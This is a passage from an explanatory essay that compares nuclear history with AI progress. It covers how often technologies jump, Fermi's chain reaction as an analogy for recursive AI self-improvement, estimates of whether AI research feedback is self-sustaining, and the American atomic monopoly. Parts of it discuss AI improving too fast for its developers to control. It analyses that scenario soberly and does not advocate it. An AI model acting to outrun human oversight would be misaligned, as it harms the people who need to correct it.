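Critics reply that cost is the wrong measure. In their view, the bomb mattered because physics allowed a weapon about a million times as energy-dense as chemical explosives, and that shaped world politics after 1945. Nobody could have predicted such a weapon from the price of TNT. The critics suspect that believers in gradual progress searched for a measure that shows no jump. If believers can choose among enough measures and periods, they will always find a smooth curve, so no invention could count against their theory.

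This is a fair warning to anyone who cites the cost figures to show that the bomb was an ordinary advance. It is less fair to AI Impacts, which reports the seven-thousand-year jump first and presents the cost comparison as weak evidence. People can also choose energy per kilogram because it makes the jump look enormous. Uranium has a similar advantage over coal as a fuel, yet *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity. Energy per kilogram matters much more to an air force, which has to carry its explosives a long way through enemy defenses, than to a power station, which can receive coal by the trainload.

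The same post compares costs per death, a measure closer to the purpose of the bombing campaigns. It takes an estimate of £5,000 for each death from firebombing, converts this to perhaps $10,000, and assumes about 100,000 deaths from each atomic bomb. On these figures, the bombs of 1945, including the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, cost about as much per death as firebombing. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs, they cost about a tenth as much. The estimate is very rough. A pound was worth about four dollars during the war, so firebombing may have cost twice what the post assumes.

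One reader of the post rejected cost as the measure and proposed the time needed to destroy each target. He argued that military planners count aircraft and targets, and that matching the atomic missions with ordinary bombs took whole campaigns. Another replied that single aircraft got through to Hiroshima and Nagasaki only because nobody was watching for them, and that a slow bomber with such a heavy load might not have survived a determined defence.

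Destruction per sortie is probably the best of the three measures for judging military advantage, because it accounts for both the bomb's low weight and its wasted energy. The second reader's objection still applies, since a bomber that defenders shoot down destroys nothing. Military advantage also depends on the number of bombs, and the United States had very few in the first years after the war.

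### How often do such jumps happen?

The bomb is one of 21 case studies in AI Impacts' survey, which covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Twenty of these trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years' progress, and 15 had at least one equal to a hundred or more. But many of the older records are poor. Only 12 trends, or 32 per cent, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of these jumps.

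*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) goes through the ten. One is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which opened in 1858 and failed after about a month. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. For a message of 140 characters, the cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. As with the bomb, there was an enormous jump on one measure and none on another that seems just as natural.

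Another is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts this 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military load across the ocean. The speed and range of aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903, but this progress appeared as a sudden jump in the Atlantic record because no aircraft could set one until it could fly the whole distance.

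The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace thinks someone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump.

Other famous inventions produced smaller jumps than their reputations suggest. AI Impacts found no substantial discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, because those deaths were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend.

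AI Impacts calls its 32 per cent a loose upper bound for technology in general because of how it chose its cases. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty for examples and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then kept the cases that looked promising and had usable data. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate investigation of 50 technologies, found a large and robust jump in about 4 of them, or 8 per cent. A commenter who described how AI Impacts had filtered its cases thought that even 8 per cent might be too high.

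Both figures also cover long stretches of history, so neither gives the chance of a jump in the next few years. AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, which would give each trend about a one per cent chance in any decade. That estimate is probably too low for a modern technology, since most of the jumps it found came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better.

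Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. The three measures closest to overall value had none, but one of these is the cost of explosives, where the data were too poor to reveal a jump. Still, the pattern suggests that a sudden rise in one AI ability is more likely than an equally sudden rise in what AI is worth to the people using it.

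AI Impacts intends the survey as a starting point for judging AI, to be adjusted for whatever is special about AI. Neither of the two AI trends it examined contained a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the performance of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was errors in labelling images up to AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known contest in 2012. Both trends end before the current generation of AI systems, and Grace acknowledges that two trends are very few.

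She concludes that if AI advances gradually, people can learn a lot about its future by tracking how fast it improves or how fast it replaces workers, but that these measurements are much less useful if the decisive progress will come in one step.

The survey also suggests that the rate of progress may change after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change came together with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but progress in explosives did speed up after 1945. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive went from 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960. That is ten more doublings in fifteen years, almost as many as the first bombs had added at once.

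## What does a nuclear chain reaction say about self-improving AI?

Another nuclear analogy for AI comes from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built at the University of Chicago in late 1942. They stacked uranium and graphite by hand for weeks before one more layer allowed the chain reaction to sustain itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks AI systems that improve their successors might cross a similar threshold.

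### The Chicago reactor

A uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits. Each may split another nucleus, be absorbed by another material or escape. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Starting from 1,000 fissions, there are 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. After 66 generations, that is about one fission if k is 0.9 and about 540,000 if k is 1.1.

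Each new layer raised k, because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. The team tracked this by leaving a piece of indium foil near the centre every night and measuring in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it (Fermi, 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 1,360 at layer 45 and 12,400 at layer 54.

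Uranium always gives off a few stray neutrons. When k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons. The counts rose so steeply because that number grows without limit as k approaches 1. Fermi could predict from the counts that the pile would reach the threshold at about layer 56. The team stopped after layer 57, when k was about 1.0006 with every neutron absorber removed.

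At that setting the reaction doubled about every minute. Popular accounts often say two minutes, perhaps because Fermi gives that figure as the "relaxation time", the time a reaction normally takes to grow about 2.7 times. The team let the pile reach only half a watt on 2 December, according to the Nuclear Museum, a Manhattan Project history site. Another twenty minutes at the same rate would have brought it to half a megawatt.

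A minute is a long time for neutrons, which typically last about a thousandth of a second in a graphite reactor. At that speed, a k of 1.0006 should double the reaction in little more than a second. The reaction grew more slowly because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed, coming from the decay of fission products on average more than ten seconds after the fission. The pile needed these delayed neutrons to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived.

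If k rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons, which appear at the moment of fission, can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. The doubling time then collapses:

| Assembly | k | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago pile | 1.0006 | 1 minute |
| The same pile, if all neutrons were prompt | 1.0006 | 1.2 seconds |
| Graphite reactor above the prompt threshold | 1.01 | 0.2 seconds |
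| Atomic bomb | about 2 | 10 billionths of a second |

The last three rows are estimates based on typical neutron lifetimes. Raising k by less than one per cent, from 1.0006 to 1.01, makes the reaction grow about 300 times as fast. In a bomb, the 81 doublings needed to split a kilogram of uranium-235 take less than a millionth of a second.

Even Fermi's team did not know k precisely in advance. They had planned a larger pile, and *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains that their test assemblies had given values of k that were too low. Fermi put the error at 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the margin by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. The team avoided an accident because they measured the pile as it grew and kept cadmium strips in it, any one of which could stop the reaction.

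### Yudkowsky's threshold

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the nuclear pile to show that a process that repeats the same step can still change abruptly. The reaction dies out when k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is 0.9994, but grows when k is 1.0006. In the AI version, people spend years making AI slowly better at AI research, until each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress then becomes too fast for the people who started it to respond.

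Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. Uranium nuclei are all alike, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so a self-improving AI would not grow at a smooth, calculable rate. He thinks it may still make sense to ask what its average multiplication factor is.

The Chicago pile is better evidence that self-improving AI could have a threshold than that its developers would lose control of it. Yudkowsky suggests that students at the university would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that layer 57 would behave much like layer 56. But Fermi found the pile easy to run by hand. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time (the time for the reaction's intensity to change by a factor of about 2.7) was about four hours. The reaction would have grown too fast for its operators to control only if k, the average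 number of new fissions caused by each fission, had risen far enough above 1 for the neutrons released immediately by fission to sustain the reaction on their own. Someone who predicts that AI will improve too fast for its developers to control therefore also has to say how far past the threshold it will go, and how long each round of improvement will take.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post made the related objection that Fermi could predict from theory which layer would matter, whereas Yudkowsky offered a general warning that surprises happen. Another reader agreed that the story made a sudden takeoff plausible, but noted that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model to quantify it.

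### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky wrote the post during a long debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. In this view, each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. If AI advances through many small innovations that developers copy and trade, no single project is likely to get far ahead of the others.

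The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, fits Hanson's picture. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. That is an average gain of about 4 per cent each.

Small steps can still produce a chain reaction. A single fission releases a tiny amount of energy, and the reaction in the pile grew because each fission led to slightly more than one other. A chain reaction is also possible when the steps are spread among many actors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows this with a model in which laboratories learn from each other. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they turn every gain of 1 into a further gain of 1.2.

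Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against one project holding the gains than against fast progress for the field as a whole.

### Two nuclear discontinuities

Grace warned in 2015 that Yudkowsky's argument and the bomb's seven-thousand-year jump in energy per kilogram involve separate discontinuities. Yudkowsky's is in the behavior of a single pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as its builders add material, while the bomb's is in the history of explosives as a whole. People who remember only that AI has been compared to nuclear weapons may confuse the two.

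She argues that the behaviour of a pile explains very little of the historical jump, which came from the move from chemical to nuclear energy. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, but chemical ones. Even if physicists had started with feeble nuclear weapons just after the discovery of fission and improved them steadily until 1945, explosives would still have improved each year by about as much as they previously had in a thousand years.

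Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Some undiscovered learning method might be as superior to today's as fission was to TNT, but the Chicago pile is no evidence for that. The pile supports only the narrower claim that a feedback loop can change its behaviour at a threshold. Whether AI research is near such a threshold depends on how much progress research effort produces.

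### A multiplication factor for AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good assumed each system could build a more capable successor. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later identified the central issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

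Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI could keep up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. It happens when

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

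Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent.

- The return to research is the long-run gain in algorithmic efficiency from one per cent more research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model. Research effort combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and the computing power used for experiments.
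- The response of research to capability is how much more research effort a developer effectively has when its AI improves.
- The response of capability to algorithms is how much better AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 10 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises this score by about 0.65 points.

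The condition then depends only on how much more productive research becomes when a model scores one point higher. If the gain is 15 per cent, algorithms eventually become about 15 per cent more efficient than they would have been, which raises the index by 0.15 × 6.5, or about one more point. Each point then produces another, much as each fission produces another when k is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. On these figures, each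 point leads to about 0.6 of another, so the loop does not sustain itself.

That result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only 0.3 of a point instead of 0.6. But one estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled in that time, the return to research would double, raising the result from 0.6 to about 1.2, above the threshold. Research effort has probably grown faster than that, which would lower the figure.

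In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where AI differs from a reactor

A reactor with k below 1 soon falls to the low power level that stray neutrons can sustain. AI research below its threshold can still advance very quickly, as long as companies keep adding people and chips, so a chart of rapid AI progress cannot show which side of the threshold AI is on. Burtsev adds that AI could cross it without any visible change at first. Above the threshold, a reactor's power grows at a constant percentage rate if k is constant, whereas AI progress would grow at a rising rate.

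AI also has no physical constant like the number of neutrons per fission. The three elasticities can change as AI improves, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people.

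Progress may also slow because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so it might improve rapidly at making software efficient but much more slowly at other work.

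Computing power may be the tightest limit on self-improving AI, because a thousand automated researchers can propose experiments faster than a company can run them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large training runs. If that continues, better algorithms will bring little benefit until companies have built the data centres to use them. But companies may have looked mainly for algorithms that suit large data centres because they were building such centres. If chips had been scarce, they might have found algorithms that help smaller training runs.

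Burtsev's model includes both diminishing returns and delay. His "recursive reproduction number" is χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. An acceleration begins when the number rises above 1 and ends when increasing difficulty pushes it back below 1, though a new discovery could then start another acceleration.

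The time needed to build each new AI system slows growth much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. In Burtsev's model, extra researchers cannot make an improvement multiply faster than the development cycle allows. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least ten months to double. Developers would have time to react. They would have much less if AI systems could improve each other through software changes that took days and required no new training run, which would be the closest AI equivalent of a reactor running on prompt neutrons alone.

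Burtsev also simulates how long AI might take to get from human-level ability to superintelligence. The simulated time ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months with very strong feedback. Nobody has measured most of the quantities he uses, so the results show how much the timing depends on the strength of the feedback but can't reliably predict dates.

### Evidence from the laboratories

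AI now does much of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and agents later writing entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its measurement that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite its test of choosing the next step in a research project, in which a Claude model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

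OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) discusses a chart showing that daily AI spending for the median OpenAI researcher rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. He guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show that the loop exists and that companies are putting more into it, but they do not measure how much more progress results. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, particularly if agents write longer code or if a shortage of chips delays experiments. Spending is better evidence, since a company would not normally pay four times as much for something useless, but it may pay for tools before it knows how valuable they are.

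Results on whole research tasks are mixed. Companies report that their models usually beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. METR also tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each one per cent gain in speed, mostly because they spent so much time on ideas that failed. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000 and started from a version that people had already improved 78 times. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The late start may have put the agents at a disadvantage, since people had already found the easiest improvements.

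Forecasts are not much firmer. In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic said there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. This could happen without a self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement might still be harder than the last, even in a fully automated laboratory.

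The missing number is how much additional research a better model makes possible. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) considers the same problem in chip design. It asks how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had only the computers of 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had those of 2018. Intel couldn't get computers from 2018, but an AI company can give some teams its newest model and others last year's, with the same number of chips, and compare their results after several months. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this kind. If the gain per index point keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, the loop is getting closer to sustaining itself.

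## What did the American atomic monopoly achieve?

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The monopoly won the United States few concessions from the Soviet Union, though people who expect a single company or state to dominate through AI often have this period in mind. The Americans had few bombs and did not want another war, and Stalin was careful never to look frightened.

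### A small arsenal

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (thousands of tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

The Department of Energy (1993) kept these official figures secret until long afterward. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures, including 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. In both series the arsenal is tiny for most of the monopoly and grows quickly near the end.

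Even the official count may overstate the early arsenal. In April 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any. The arsenal grew later because of better designs. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 showed that leaving a gap around the core, so that the surrounding metal picked up speed before striking it, raised the yield by 75 per cent for the same amount of material. The first mass-produced bomb followed in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet test.

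Aircraft were scarce too. In 1947 Strategic Air Command, responsible for long-range bombing, had 22 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, according to Jacob Battle. Demobilisation had halved its manpower, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and controlled their assembly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counts about 30 suitable aircraft in 1948, all based in New Mexico.

Hardly anyone knew how small the arsenal was. A month after Hiroshima, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. In January 1946 another group of planners assumed they had 196, but the true number was about seven. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes President Truman as visibly shocked when he learned the real figure in 1947. As late as 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission,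 complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Secrecy may have helped the United States to bluff, but it also led American generals and diplomats to rely on bombs the country did not have.

### What an atomic offensive would have done

In May 1949 a committee of six officers, two each from the air force, army and navy, reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the current war plan. Under this plan, Strategic Air Command would attack targets in 70 Soviet cities within about 30 days. Historians put the number of bombs at 133, more than twice the whole stockpile of 1948. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated the results:

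- Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, though not permanently, and oil refining would suffer more.
- Up to 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be casualties.
- The Soviet government would not surrender or lose control, and most of its people would become more willing to fight.
- The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, until it ran short of fuel.

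The committee's doubts about a Soviet surrender are understandable, since the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and kept fighting. The estimate was also optimistic because it assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The committee left out the chances of delivery because the Joint Chiefs were studying them separately.

The services were quarrelling over money at the time. The air force wanted to build its strategy around atomic bombing, and later that year senior admirals argued in Congress that such a strategy could not win a war. The committee's chairman, Harmon, came from the air force, so it had less reason to belittle the bomb than a purely naval committee might have had. It called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly to the Soviet war economy, and it favoured using it early. But it expected the bomb to help the Allies win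 a long war, with Soviet troops probably occupying much of Europe in the meantime, which is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, gave one of the shortest estimates, and General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, gave one of the longest.

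| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Groves | 1945 | A Soviet bomb might take up to twenty years |
| Authors of the "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | The monopoly would probably last until 1956 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | July 1949 | A Soviet bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably in mid-1953 |

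Bush and Conant were nearly right in their estimate of four years. The Soviet test came four years and eleven months after their memorandum, and four years and six weeks after the first American test. They knew the basic science was no secret, and they did not think the United States could keep control of the raw materials.

Groves reasoned from the state of Soviet industry, which he compared in 1948 to an oxcart beside an automobile. He also believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and could not soon learn to exploit it. This had some basis, since by the end of the war the Americans and British controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. But lower-grade ore is plentiful, and Stalin was willing to pay for it. According to a historian Zaidi and Dafoe cite, the Soviet programme cost even more than the American one.

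In a report dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953. By then an American aircraft flying over the Pacific had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. Many officials had been so sure of the American lead that they opposed setting up any system to detect a Soviet test.

### Spies, a published report and a proof

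Soviet agents obtained a very large amount of information. Ord reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reviewed about 3,000 pages in one batch in 1944, and that another Soviet estimate puts the total at 10,000. In September 1941, John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb, around the time American scientists were first reading it.

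Some of this information corrected serious mistakes. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the material that slows the neutrons. Such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were planning reactors that used unenriched uranium, and they almost immediately worked out that the uranium should be in separate lumps. That year they also learned that a reactor would make plutonium, which is much easier to purify than bomb-grade uranium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

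Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its first atomic bomb. In their next test, in September 1951, Soviet scientists used a lighter, more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that without the American design they would have succeeded about two years later than they did. The estimate is uncertain because the team behind the second bomb could draw on experience from the first.

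The Soviets also learned that a bomb was possible. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets, because a government that funds such a project risks spending a fortune and getting nothing. In his account, Soviet leaders expanded their project in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. No security system could have hidden the fact that the bomb worked once the Americans had used it. Secrecy itself also gave the Soviets a clue in 1940, when their physicists noticed that well-known American scientists had stopped publishing and guessed why.

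Scholars disagree about how much the Soviets gained from the Smyth Report, which the American government published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves supported publication because he wanted a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. Ord thinks the report was relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew most of it. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful and note that the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Both could be right, because only Kurchatov and a few colleagues had seen the stolen papers, and thousands of engineers needed something they could read openly.

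The first edition of the report also contained one real leak, a sentence mentioning that a by-product of fission had unexpectedly poisoned the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Groves had the sentence removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers who compared the two editions noticed the omission.

The Soviet Union needed uranium, which neither spies nor published reports could supply. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) treats the uranium shortage as the main limit on the Soviet timetable. According to Kurchatov, uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany let the first Soviet plutonium reactor start about a year earlier. If espionage saved the Soviets two years, the monopoly would have lasted about six years without it, still far less than Groves expected.

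### Bargaining with the bomb

The bomb had its greatest effect in the first month of the monopoly. Japan surrendered six days after the destruction of Nagasaki, though historians still dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August contributed. After that, the United States was bargaining with the Soviet Union, which, unlike Japan, had not just lost a war.

James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet government more flexible about Eastern Europe. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and made no concessions on Romania or Bulgaria. By December Byrnes had concluded that the bomb was not helping and adopted a plan for international control instead. During the monopoly, Communists tightened their hold on Poland, Romania,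 Bulgaria and Hungary, and took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

Iran is a more promising example of leverage. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past an agreed deadline in March 1946, then left within a few months. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also offered Stalin an oil agreement and complained to the United Nations.

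The American atomic monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from cutting the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent B-29s to Britain the following month, and newspapers treated them as atomic bombers, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. The monopoly may have discouraged him from shooting at the transport planes, but he could have had other reasons to avoid a war, and the airlift's success explains why he ended the blockade.

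Korea offers better evidence that the monopoly restrained Stalin. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949 but agreed to it in early 1950. According to a Soviet summary of his talks with Kim Il-sung that April, he cited the new Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China as reasons why the Americans were less likely to interfere. The United States had also withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in June 1949. The monopoly may have delayed the war, but its effect can't be separated from those of the Chinese victory and the American withdrawal.

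Historians disagree about how much the United States gained from its nuclear advantage. Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991), argues that the nuclear balance strongly affected policy, because American officials saw their superiority as a wasting asset and became bolder or more cautious as it changed. Most of his evidence comes from the years after 1949, when the United States had far more bombs. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) presents the hope of atomic leverage as largely an illusion. George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), finds it puzzling that the United States did so little with its position. Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) argues that throughout the Cold War the Soviets eventually matched each American advance, and the United States could never exploit its superiority.

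Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) focuses on how little each government knew about the other's programme. This helps explain the poor results of bargaining, since a threat's effect depends on what the other side believes. Holloway, who offers perhaps the best explanation of Soviet behaviour, thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but less willing to compromise, because any concession might look like fear. That fits both the Berlin blockade, which stopped short of fighting, and the Soviet refusals to compromise over Eastern Europe.

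The United States did gain some security. It sent most of its soldiers home after 1945 and could still promise, in the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. Many officials thought the bomb made that possible. Protecting allies was much easier than getting a rival to give up territory it already held.

### Proposals for a preventive war

Some Americans thought the country should use the monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe list Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept international control or have its atomic facilities bombed. The political writer James Burnham preferred subversion, with air strikes if that failed. Bertrand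 Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, and a listener at one of his talks remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. He reasoned that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that a war would be far worse once both had the bomb.

Russell's argument depended on war being almost inevitable. He seems to have been wrong about that, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, though luck may have helped prevent one.

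Truman's government never adopted these proposals. Voters were tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Many also believed that diplomacy, alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion. A limited strike would probably have turned into a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Crude estimates from the time put Soviet deaths in the millions and deaths among America's allies in the hundreds of thousands or more.

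A preventive American attack on the Soviet atomic program might not have worked. American planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic facilities were, and for much of the monopoly they had too few bombs to attack many targets at once.

Overconfidence also favoured peace, because a government that expects its monopoly to last until 1953 or 1956 has little reason to start a war in 1948. Zaidi and Dafoe think that reliable intelligence about Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a strike. Similarly, letting AI rivals watch each other might not always make them safer, since clear evidence that a competitor is months from catching up might tempt the leader to act while it still can.

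### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious alternative was to give up the monopoly. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it and to start negotiating over its control. Churchill rejected the idea. Ord writes that Bohr won Roosevelt over, while Zaidi and Dafoe think he mostly made Roosevelt see him as a possible security risk. Ord adds that the United States would have lost little by telling Stalin, since Soviet spies had already reported the project.

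In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a detailed plan, written largely by consultants under Oppenheimer. The consultants did not believe that inspection alone would work, because if countries could legally mine and enrich uranium, inspectors would have to guess what each one intended. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its territory if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on uranium that the authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. No such treatment exists, and other scientists criticised this part of the plan soon after its publication.

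Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, partly because Congress trusted him. Baruch's version of June 1946 differed in several ways:

- No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules.
- Punishment would be swift and could include atomic attack.
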